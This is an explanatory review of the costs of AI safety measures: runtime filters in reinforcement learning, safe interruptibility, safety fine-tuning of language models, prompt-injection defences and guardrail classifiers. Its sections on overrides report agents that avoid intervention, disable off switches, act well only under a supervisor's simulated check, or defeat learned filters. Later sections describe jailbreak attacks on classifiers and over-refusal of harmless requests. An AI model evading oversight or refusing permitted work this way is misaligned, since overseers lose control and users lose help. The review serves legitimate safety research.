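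A correction penalty distinguishes the two proposals again. If the penalty is α times the squared correction, it is 196α for +24° and only 4α for +12°, so learning moves the proposals back towards the safe range. Markgraf and colleagues point out that a penalty in the reward also affects the estimate of long-term value. The policy can therefore learn to avoid situations that lead to corrections later, and its proposals can move well inside the safe range. A method that only compares each proposal with its correction can move the proposal no further than the edge of that range.

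The penalty has to suit the task. In tests by Markgraf and colleagues, it clearly improved the performance of the learning algorithm A2C on a pendulum and a drone, but slightly worsened it on a navigation task where the best route runs close to obstacles. Penalties for intervention also had mixed effects in a benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues.

For the drone, α = 10 was enough to give the same average return, 210.7, with and without the filter. That is 3.4 points lower than with α = 1. But returns were much less consistent without the filter, with a standard deviation of 50 instead of 14. Every policy in the study broke the limits when it flew unfiltered, so this one still needed its filter for safety.

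Zhang and colleagues took the opposite approach, training their humanoid robot's policy on the task reward alone, with no penalty for corrections. This avoids updates in which the safety and task objectives conflict. Judging by the drone results, it also makes the policy more likely to depend on the filter.

### How common is dependence?

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran the largest test of dependence on the filter, in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, with ten random seeds for each set-up, and tested every agent with and without a filter. They concluded that dependence develops "sometimes", and that whether it does depends partly on the random seed.

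The table shows the share of successful dockings for agents trained with PPO and a filter. One type of filter simulates a backup controller to check whether an action is safe, and the other compares the spacecraft's state with a safe set the designers worked out beforehand. The penalty was 0.001 for each step in which the filter intervened, while a successful docking earned 1.

| Task and filter | Penalty | Success with filter | Success without filter |
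|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions, simulated backup | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions, simulated backup | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions, simulated backup | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions, simulated backup | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| Docking in two dimensions, known safe set | No | 85% | 83% |
| Docking in two dimensions, known safe set | Yes | 88% | 89% |

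The penalty made dependence less likely but did not always prevent it. Dependence also doesn't always show up in the task success rate. In the fifth row, removing the filter barely affected docking, but the agents broke the safety rules on an average of 155 out of 230 steps. With the penalty, they broke them on about one step per attempt.

Across all their experiments, Hamilton and colleagues found that agents trained without a filter but with a penalty for violations were consistently among the best. If exploration has to be safe, they recommend training with a filter and an intervention penalty. In two-dimensional docking with a known safe set, agents trained that way succeeded 89% of the time with the filter off, compared with 68% for agents trained with only the violation penalty.

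Dependence can also be useful if the filter will always be there. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes controllers that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. The shield made it practical to wait longer between commands, so policies without one used 1.27 to 1.84 times as many control steps per episode as policies with one.

### Comparing trained safety with filtered safety

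The simplest way to measure how much a filter reduces performance is to run the same policy with the filter on and then off, but this is misleading when the policy depends on the filter. The drone policy at α = 1 scored 214.1 with the filter and 31.2 without it, so this test gives a tax of 31.2 − 214.1 = −182.9 points, as if the filter had improved performance almost sevenfold. A better baseline is a separate policy trained without the filter. One such policy scored 222.1, which gives a tax of 8.0 points.

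Turning off the filter on a policy that trained with one shows what would happen if the filter failed, but not how safe the policy would have become if training had been its only protection. To compare runtime enforcement with safety training fairly, researchers need at least three systems: a policy that trained for safety without a filter, the same policy with a filter added, and a policy that trained with the filter.

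The choice of penalty then depends partly on how reliable the filter is. If the filter is off on a share $p$ of flights, the α = 1 policy has an average return of $214.1 - 182.9p$, while the α = 10 policy averages 210.7 whatever $p$ is. The heavier penalty gives a higher return once $p$ exceeds 3.4/182.9, or about 1.9%. This calculation leaves out the damage from crashes, which would favour the heavier penalty even at lower failure rates.

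### When the agent should ignore an override

Adaptation, an advantage so far, can be harmful when the override is a human operator's emergency stop. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains while the robot is outside, and a person shuts it down and brings it in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, working outside therefore earns 0.5 on average. A robot that counts the interruptions as part of its task will learn to stay inside, even though its designers want the boxes from outside.

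Orseau and Armstrong represent interruptions as a temporary change of policy:

$$\pi_{\text{int}}(a \mid s) = \theta\, I(s)\, \pi_{\text{stop}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta\, I(s)\big)\, \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $I(s)$ is the probability of a call to interrupt in state $s$, $\theta$ is the probability that the interruption takes effect, and $\pi_{\text{stop}}$ is what the agent does when interrupted. A policy is called *safely interruptible* if, despite interruptions throughout training, it approaches the behaviour that would be best if there were no further interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that learn at once.

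They proved that an algorithm called Q-learning has this property and one called Sarsa doesn't. Both estimate the long-run value $Q(s,a)$ of each action by moving it towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{next}})$$

Q-learning's target uses the best action available in the next state $s'$, even if an interruption prevents the agent from taking it. Sarsa's target uses the action that actually comes next, so any reward lost to an interruption lowers the value of the actions that led to it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own uninterrupted policy.

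The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so some interruptions have to fail. For example, the proofs allow interruptions to succeed with probability $\theta_t = 1 - 1/\ln t$, in which case about 7% would still fail after a million steps. The guarantee doesn't cover a filter that blocks a dangerous action every time, because the agent can't learn the value of an action it never takes.

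### Four learning objectives

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended this result to almost any kind of override. Its framework adds to the usual description of an environment a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which gives the probability that the agent carries out action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. Because this function can depend on the whole policy, it covers supervisors who inspect the policy's network or first test the policy in a simulation, as well as ordinary filters.

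An agent has an *adversarial state incentive* if it prefers to move to states where overrides restrict it less. It has an *adversarial policy incentive* if it chooses its proposals, or the structure of its policy, to avoid an override at the current step. Despite its name, the policy incentive includes harmless adaptation, such as proposing a safe route because the filter would block the unsafe one.

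| Objective | Example | Effect of overrides on learning | State incentive | Policy incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies, which vary whole policies and keep those that earn most | Agent accounts for all of them | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | Agent ignores them | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Sarsa with the next action drawn from the proposed policy | Agent ignores them | No | No |
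| Empirical policy value | Sarsa with the next action actually carried out | Agent accounts for later ones but not the current one | Yes | No |

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in a small environment with a flawed reward. Agents could choose a real task or a simulated version of it. The real task was worth 2 points if they did it properly and 3 if they exploited the flaw, while the simulated version was worth 0 or 1. Before letting an agent act on the real task, a supervisor checked what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent lost 3 points.

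Each algorithm produced the same result in all 100 of its training runs. The two algorithms that ignore overrides kept trying to exploit the real task, and the supervisor kept stopping them. The other version of Sarsa learned to go to the simulation, where nobody intervened. Evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the real task. No algorithm learned to do the real task properly. Langlois and Everitt consider the agents that ignored overrides arguably the best of these, despite earning the least, because they made the flaw in the reward obvious.

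Their results also showed that the difference depends on the algorithm's objective. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) had attributed it to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following ("on-policy", like Sarsa) or about another one ("off-policy", like Q-learning), but the version of Sarsa that ignores overrides is also on-policy.

Ignoring overrides has a drawback, which appeared in two gridworld tasks. In one, an agent can disable its off switch, and in the other it can drink whisky that makes its later actions partly random. The algorithms that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, while others avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

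### What later experiments add

The solution Langlois and Everitt suggest is for the algorithm to record the action the policy proposes instead of the action carried out. The override then becomes part of the environment, and even Q-learning will adapt to it. This works only if the override depends only on the current state and the proposed action. The drone study is consistent with this, since PPO recorded the proposals and the policy adapted to the filter. However, Langlois and Everitt's proofs don't cover PPO, and they assume problems small enough to store the values in a table.

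The filter still affects what PPO learns when the training data record the executed action. Hamilton and colleagues tried this on the two-dimensional docking task with a known safe set, and none of the agents' attempts succeeded, with or without the filter. On the pendulum, the agents lasted all 200 steps with the filter but an average of only 65 without it. PPO computes its updates as if the recorded actions came from its own policy, but some of them are the filter's corrections.

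There is less evidence on whether agents learn to get around a filter. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to defeat a filter that was itself a trained model. A penalty for corrections could encourage this. With an accurate filter, the agent can avoid the penalty only by acting safely, but if the filter makes mistakes, the agent can also avoid it by exploiting them. Interventions could therefore fall because the agent has become safer or because it has learned to get around the filter. In the docking task, where the safe set was known, the penalty cut interventions from 242 per attempt to about one. Violations with the filter off also fell, from 155 to about one, which is good evidence that those agents had become safer.

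Avoiding the performance loss from enforcement conflicts with keeping a policy safely interruptible, because the first requires the policy to adapt to its filter and the second requires it to learn as if interruptions will not happen again. Designers who want both could record the policy's proposed action when a routine filter overrides it and the executed action when a person presses the emergency stop. Langlois and Everitt's results support this for simple algorithms such as Q-learning, but PPO would need a different method for the emergency stops.

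## What does it cost to train safety into a language model?

Safety training has reduced language models' accuracy on reasoning tests by anywhere from almost nothing to half. The size of the drop depends largely on which training examples developers use and whether they also protect the model's other skills. Safety training can also teach a model to refuse harmless requests, which ordinary ability tests don't measure.

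### How safety training erodes other skills

Fine-tuning on refusals changes the same weights that the model uses for mathematics or translation. The training algorithm computes a *gradient*, which measures how fast the error on the training examples would rise if each weight increased. It then moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient.

Let $g_{\text{safe}}$ be the gradient for the safety examples, $g_{\text{gen}}$ the gradient for a general skill and $\eta$ the step size. Sun and colleagues use the standard approximation for small steps, in which one step of safety training changes the error on the general skill by

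$$-\eta\,\langle g_{\text{gen}},\, g_{\text{safe}}\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. If the sum is negative, the two goals pull the weights in opposite directions and the general error rises. For example, in a model with only two weights, where $g_{\text{gen}} = (1, 0)$ and $g_{\text{safe}} = (-0.6, 0.8)$, the sum is −0.6, so a step that lowers the safety error by $\eta$ raises the general error by $0.6\eta$. Sun and colleagues also attribute the tax to poor training data and badly calibrated refusals.

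The first measured losses were modest. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues reported "minimal regressions" on language tasks after training a model on human preferences, according to *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026). Lin and colleagues later traced how task scores changed as models earned more reward for preferred answers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* lists translation, reading comprehension and question answering among the skills that got worse. The best remedy Lin and colleagues found was averaging the model's weights from before and after training.

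### A large loss in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, fine-tuned three of them, each with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. In one training set, DirectRefusal, a short, fixed piece of reasoning came before each refusal. In the other, SafeChain, the reasoning was long. They then tested the models on competition mathematics, general mathematics and graduate-level science, and asked them 1,000 new harmful questions. These are the results for the model s1.1-32B:

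| Stage | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain instead | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 30.9 points, more than the model had gained from learning to reason. The model solved 4 of the 30 competition problems, down from 12. Training took only ten minutes on eight processors, so by Leike's classification the method had a very small development tax but a very large performance tax.

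SafeChain did less damage but was also less effective. It lowered the model LIMO's accuracy on the science test from 49.5% to 41.4% and slightly raised its rate of harmful answers, from 29.5% to 30.5%. DeepSeek's model lost only one point on the same test. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because a larger DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain examples, so they resembled what the smaller one would write anyway.

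This experiment is closer to a worst case than to normal practice. The training data contained only harmful questions and refusals, with no general problems mixed in to preserve other skills, and the models went through it five times. DirectRefusal may also have trained them to stop reasoning early. But shorter reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off.

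### Learning to refuse harmless requests

Safety examples can teach a model to recognise harmful requests by their wording instead of their purpose. Suppose the word "poison" appears in 200 training prompts, and 190 of them ask for help with a crime. A model that refuses every prompt with that word gets 95% of them right. But if most real users who mention poison are worried parents and gardeners, refusing will usually be wrong.

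Stock refusals in training data can strengthen a model's habit of refusing safe prompts that look unsafe. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) explains that safety datasets often begin each refusal with the same boilerplate, so training links that boilerplate to surface features that the harmful prompts share. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) describes several tests that use safe prompts to check for this problem, including XSTest, which is handwritten, and OR-Bench, which has 80,000 prompts. It also cites evidence that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer, where a refusal usually begins.

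In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to resist *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in a document or web page the model reads. They put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. Before training, Llama 3 refused the first question 0.5% of the time and the second 4%. After training with a defence called StruQ, it refused the first 6% of the time and the second 90%, and its accuracy on the second fell from 62% to 5%.

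The test is hard for such defences because injected instructions also tend to come after the real task. In a second experiment without this problem, adding one word common in attacks, such as "sudo" or "override", to a harmless prompt raised false refusals by up to 50%, while similar technical words had no such effect.

### Protecting skills during safety training

Sun and colleagues propose orthogonal gradient projection, which removes the part of each safety step that would affect chosen general skills. In the two-weight example, it changes the safety gradient from (−0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8). A small step then leaves the general error unchanged but lowers the safety error by only $0.64\eta$ instead of $\eta$. The algorithm uses about 200 examples per skill to estimate which directions to protect, and it updates the estimate every few steps.

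They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In safety training, the model first imitated good answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Higher scores are better throughout the table.

| Test | Before | Ordinary safety training | With averaged weights | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests (StrongReject) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 73.4 | 97.1 |
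| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 60.4 | 64.0 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Language tasks with misleading wording (AdvGLUE) | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 72.9 | 70.6 |

Projection reduced the loss in instruction following from 12.4 points to 0.4 with no loss of safety on StrongReject. Averaging the weights recovered some ability but lost over two-fifths of the safety gain. On MMLU, projection did worse than ordinary training. Sun and colleagues report that their "average gain" rose from 33.98% to 42.74%, but this figure combines safety and ability scores, so it does not measure the alignment tax.

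Developers have to choose which skills to protect. When Sun and colleagues protected only helpfulness in a related experiment, the model scored 1.9 on the factual questions, compared with 3.4 when they also protected truthfulness. In the imitation stage, projection lengthened training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Mixing in 10,000 general examples, the traditional way to preserve skills, took more than four hours.

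### Adding safety earlier

Developers can also add safety before fine-tuning begins. *Alignment Pretraining* trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text that included about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well. In each test scenario, the models chose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers. The share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions that the synthetic documents had not targeted. The benefit lasted through later fine-tuning. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the fine-tuned model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model without the extra documents.

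The average score on seven ability tests fell from 49% to 45%, or to 47% when the documents appeared only near the end of pretraining. The drop to 45% is a relative loss of 8%, and scores on two of the tests fell by 11 points each, though the researchers call the safety tax minimal. They trained each version only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance. How a model chooses between two written options is also weak evidence of how it would behave as an agent.

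*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model learns from examples it wrote itself. For each prompt, harmful or harmless, the model writes notes on the user's goal, the relevant facts and the likely consequences, then its reasoning and an answer. A judge model then discards poor examples.

With Qwen3-8B, mid-training reduced the share of successful attacks from 25.4% to 4.9% and raised the average ability score from 70.3 to 77.1. Three-quarters of the prompts were harmless and taught the model general skills, so the higher ability score doesn't show that safety training has a negative tax. A fairer comparison is with a model that skipped mid-training, after both had been fine-tuned on equal amounts of safety and general data. The best model without mid-training scored 78.3 on ability and let 10.5% of attacks through.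 The version with mid-training scored 78.1 and let 3.4% through, so the extra safety lowered the ability score by 0.2 points.

The effects of safety training can fade if later training includes no safety data. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their model and one that had learned from the *Alignment Pretraining* documents on general data alone. Attacks then succeeded 5.1% of the time against their model and 18.0% of the time against the other. The mix of training examples also mattered. In tests on a smaller model, training only on harmful prompts stopped every attack but sharply increased refusals of harmless requests and reduced the model's ability.

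### Measurements from November 2026

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared safety training methods on reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. The paper's own method uses a grader model to score both the reasoning and the answer for safety. It also trains on general problems and removes the part of each safety update that conflicts with learning to solve them.

The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 65.5 on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge before safety training. Five existing methods lowered this average by 2.0 to 5.6 points, while SAVeR² lowered it by 0.7. These losses are far smaller than the 31 points lost in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. Sun, Liu and colleagues describe SAVeR² as "effectively eliminating the safety tax", although the score on one coding test fell from 39.8 to 33.7.

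Safety training affected refusals more than ability. On harmless prompts designed to look suspicious, the original model refused 4.7% of the time. After training with STAR-1, an existing method, it refused 35.0%. After SAVeR² training without harmless examples, it refused 47.7%. Adding such examples reduced this to 22.3%, but the average safety score fell from 99.0 to 96.1. The 0.7-point ability loss appears to have been measured on the version that refused 47.7%, since its safety scores match those published with the ability results. Refusal rates in everyday use would be much lower, because few real requests look this suspicious. Even so, someone who tested only mathematics, coding and knowledge would conclude that this model had almost no alignment tax.

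In the study's largest model, which has 671 billion parameters, SAVeR² raised the share of safe answers from 94.6% to 98.8%, while the general knowledge score fell from 86.6 to 85.3. Outside researchers can't repeat such comparisons on closed models like Claude or GPT because they don't have access to the versions from before safety training.

### Constrained training for language models

Developers can also use the Lagrangian method described earlier, which puts a price on harm and adjusts it until average harm fits a budget. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) starts from Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score an answer's helpfulness, $r(x,y)$, and another to score its harm, $c(x,y)$. With a penalty $\beta$ for moving away from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best policy at a given price $\lambda$ is

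$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give a detailed answer, with helpfulness 2 and harm 1, or a cautious one, with helpfulness 1 and harm 0. With $\beta = 1$ and no penalty on harm, the best policy gives the detailed answer 73% of the time. Limiting average harm to 0.1 requires a penalty of about 3.2 per unit of harm, which lowers that share to 10%. Average helpfulness falls from 1.73 to 1.10.

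The paper applies this adjustment while the model runs, but the same objective can also be used in training. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives each of several safety constraints its own weight.

A budget for harm alone has an obvious loophole, since a model that refuses everything does no harm. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) therefore adds a second budget, for refusals of harmless requests, in a method for models that read both images and text. For a harmless request, the basic reward is

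$$0.65\,p_f + 0.35\,(1 - p_r)$$

where $p_f$ is the probability that the answer is useful and $p_r$ the probability that it is a refusal. A refusal earns 0, a useless answer that isn't a refusal earns 0.35, and a useful answer earns 1. If refusals exceed their budget, their price rises and each one loses further reward. The scorer judges only the answer, because models that judge whether a request is harmful flag too many harmless ones.

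### A geometric account of the tax

Young offers a theory of when safety and ability conflict. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, which we can picture as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. The theory assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each ability to another, and that training can shift the representations by at most a distance $B$. If $\alpha$ is the angle between safety and an ability, the *tax rate* for that ability is

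$$\tau = \cos^2 \alpha$$

The rate is zero at a right angle, so training can improve safety without affecting the ability. More generally, the largest safety gain that leaves the ability unchanged is $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$.

Suppose the angle is 120°, which gives a tax rate of 0.25. Training can then achieve 87% of the maximum safety gain without reducing the ability, which is the point where orthogonal projection stops. Accepting an ability loss of $0.1B$ raises this to 91%, and achieving the full gain requires a loss of $0.5B$. The last few points of safety therefore require the most ability loss per point.

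Because the tax rate is a squared value, it doesn't show whether safety training improves or harms an ability. Angles of 60° and 120° both give a rate of 0.25, but at 60° the training improves the ability. Young allows for such a negative tax elsewhere in the theory.

The theory makes two predictions that researchers could test. If they can measure the angles before safety training, they should be able to forecast which abilities will suffer. The theory also divides the tax rate into a permanent part, $\tau_0$, and a part caused by crowding:

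$$\tau \approx \tau_0 + \frac{m'}{d}$$

Here $m'$ is the number of abilities with no real connection to safety, and $d$ is the number of dimensions. With 100 such abilities, crowding adds 0.024 in a model with 4,096 dimensions but only 0.006 in one with 16,384. So a tax that shrinks as models grow would come from crowding, while one that levels off would reflect a real conflict between safety and other abilities. But if the number of abilities grows as fast as the number of dimensions, crowding does not shrink in larger models.

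Young points out that the theory fits earlier findings only in retrospect and does not count them as evidence. Figures from Sun, Liu and colleagues allow a rough check. STAR-1 lowered ability scores by 2.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 4.0 at 7 billion and 4.7 at 14 billion. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, lowered them by 1.7, 3.8 and 0.9 points at the same sizes. Neither method's loss shrinks steadily as models grow, but test scores measure the angles in the theory only indirectly.

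### Can safety training make an agent less safe?

Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that teaching agents to refuse can reduce both ability and safety. Instructions for making a weapon are harmful whoever asks for them, so a model can learn to recognise them from the text. But the harm in deleting a user's account depends on whether someone with the authority approved it. If that information isn't in the text the model reads, training can't teach the model to check it. The model instead learns surface features, which lead it to block harmless actions and miss attacks with unfamiliar wording. Li and Zhao conclude that a mechanism outside the model should hold the list of permissions and check each action against it.

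Their evidence comes from three earlier studies that they co-wrote. One is Li, Yu and colleagues' work on surface features. Another found that even leading models without this kind of training often chose tools with more authority than the task needed. The third, Li and Zhao's *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), provides the main evidence that training can backfire. It tested agents on 97 tasks such as banking and travel booking. A separate test used 289 attacks and 61 harmless technical texts.

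| Model | Defence training | Tasks completed | Attacks refused | Harmless texts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 86.6% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 80.4% | 37.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 63.9% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 50.5% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 14.4% | 18.0% | 54.5% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 1.0% | 6.6% | 36.1% |

In three of the four cases, the trained model completed fewer tasks and refused fewer attacks. Many failures happened at the first step, before the agent had read anything that could contain an attack. Llama 3 with StruQ failed at this step on 77% of tasks, usually because its output was malformed. It still completed 80% of tasks, so it must have recovered from most of these failures.

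The attack test is less convincing. It includes requests such as one for realistic dialogue about software exploits for a novel, whereas StruQ and SecAlign are meant to defend against instructions hidden in outside material. The trained models' poor results on such requests show that the training damaged a skill they already had, but not that it failed to protect them from hidden instructions.

The best evidence that defence training need not severely reduce ability comes from the same study. Meta SecAlign, a later defence that puts untrusted text in its own marked part of the input, completed 85.6% of tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, only one point below Llama 3 8B without defence training, and did not increase false refusals. However, the model refused 68.0% of attacks, down from 79.6% before the training, which still supports the claim that training can reduce safety.

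Li and Zhao object that Meta SecAlign works only if someone has already identified the untrusted text. But their external mechanism also requires information about where instructions came from and what the user has authorised, and they list both as open problems. A system that has this information could also put it in the model's input, and developers could train the model to use it. The external check would still have the advantage of applying the permissions mechanically, whatever the model has learned.

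## What do guardrail classifiers on language models cost?

Anthropic's most efficient guardrail classifier adds about 1% to the compute a large model uses and blocks about one query in 2,000. It is built to detect only requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Open guard models cover many more kinds of harm but make far more mistakes, especially on inputs unlike their training data. Because a classifier doesn't change the main model's weights, its alignment tax consists of added compute, delay and wrongly blocked queries.

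### What a classifier reads and when it acts

*SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against *jailbreaks* (prompts that get round a model's safety measures), sorts guardrails by when they act. A classifier that reads the prompt can reject it before the main model starts work, but some harmful prompts look innocent. A classifier that reads the answer has more information, but it delays the response if it needs the whole answer first. A third type reads the model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. It can run while the model is writing, but building one requires access to the model's internals.

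An *exchange classifier* reads the prompt and answer together. This helps when the prompt sets up a code, because an answer in code can look harmless to a classifier that has not seen the prompt.

Most of these classifiers produce a score, and the system acts when the score passes a threshold $\tau$. The threshold determines two error rates:

$$\text{false blocks} = P(\text{score} > \tau \mid \text{harmless}), \qquad \text{missed harm} = P(\text{score} \le \tau \mid \text{harmful})$$

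Suppose a classifier's scores for harmless requests follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for harmful requests follow a bell curve with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 1.5 blocks 6.7% of harmless requests and misses 6.7% of harmful ones. Raising the threshold to 3.09 reduces false blocks to 0.1%, but the classifier misses 54% of harmful requests. Only a better classifier can improve both rates. One that gave harmful requests a mean score of 5 would miss 2.8% of them at the 3.09 threshold.

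Developers face a similar choice between guard models. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) tested different ones on the same research agent. With GPT-5 as the guard, the system stopped 62.5% of attacks and refused 5.9% of harmless requests. With GPT-4o, it stopped 53.6% and refused 3.7%.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described Anthropic's first system of this kind. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics in plain language, and had a language model generate prompts and answers on each topic. They used these examples to train one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. After every token of an answer, the output classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if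 the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read the answer as the model writes it, but some harmful text may appear before the block, as happened in 1.17% of 10,000 jailbreak attempts.

Over more than 3,000 hours, 183 active participants attacked an early prototype without finding a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

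Constrained training sets limits on harm, whereas Sharma and colleagues set limits on false blocks for an improved version that covered only chemical weapons. They then chose the thresholds that stopped the most jailbreaks within those limits. The system could add at most 0.5 percentage points of false blocks on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, the set of harmless prompts that look suspicious. It could falsely block at most 5% of single WildChat questions.

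The improved classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The 86% is high partly because the researchers kept only attacks that worked on a model without safety training. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, refusals rose by 19, or 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post about the research, reports that this rise was not statistically significant.

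Sharma and colleagues estimated that the classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%, based on Anthropic's prices per token and assuming an efficient implementation. The average request contained 19,323 input tokens and produced 607 output tokens, so about 97% of the tokens the classifiers had to process were input.

Refusal rates also differ widely between users, which the average does not show. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level science test. In real conversations about chemistry, the model itself refused 3.6% of requests and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the rise in refusals in general traffic. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness, so developers can reduce false blocks by spending more on computing. The false-block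 rate also depends on the scope of the rules, and was about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic when Sharma and colleagues trained the improved classifiers on the prototype's broader rules.

The study also compared classifiers with safety training. On a sample of prompts from the attacks on the prototype, a model without safety training gave harmful answers about 16% of the time. Safety training reduced this to 14%. Adding the prototype's input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding both classifiers to 0.5%. The comparison is not quite even, because the safety training covered many kinds of harm while the classifiers focused on a few.

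In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack the version of its classifiers that guards against chemical weapons questions. In about 3,700 hours of attempts, 339 people got past the classifiers on at least one of eight questions. Four got past them on all eight, one with a universal jailbreak.

### A cheap probe with a stronger classifier behind it

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could scatter a request across harmless-looking text, or make the model disguise its answer. These attacks also lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions, from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another.

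An exchange classifier was harder to fool, but it used 50% more compute than the older pair because a larger model had to read the answers. To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues built a *cascade*, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

The final design replaces the small classifier with a *linear probe*, which multiplies each of the main model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. Because the probe reuses the main model's computation, it adds almost none of its own. In an example using open models, it needed less than a ten-thousandth of the computation used by a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

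The probe averages its scores over recent tokens, so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. When the average passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. The final score combines the two:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Probes and separate classifiers tend to make different mistakes. In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the two together let through less harm than either alone at the same rate of false blocks.

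The table compares the four designs. A "high-risk weakness" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer containing at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing relative to older design | High-risk weaknesses per million attack queries | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (older design) | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
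| Exchange classifier | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the older classifiers' computing, not of the main model's. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final design would add roughly 1% to the computing for Claude Opus 4's traffic. This is close to the 0.8% suggested by the earlier figures (3.5% of 23.7%).

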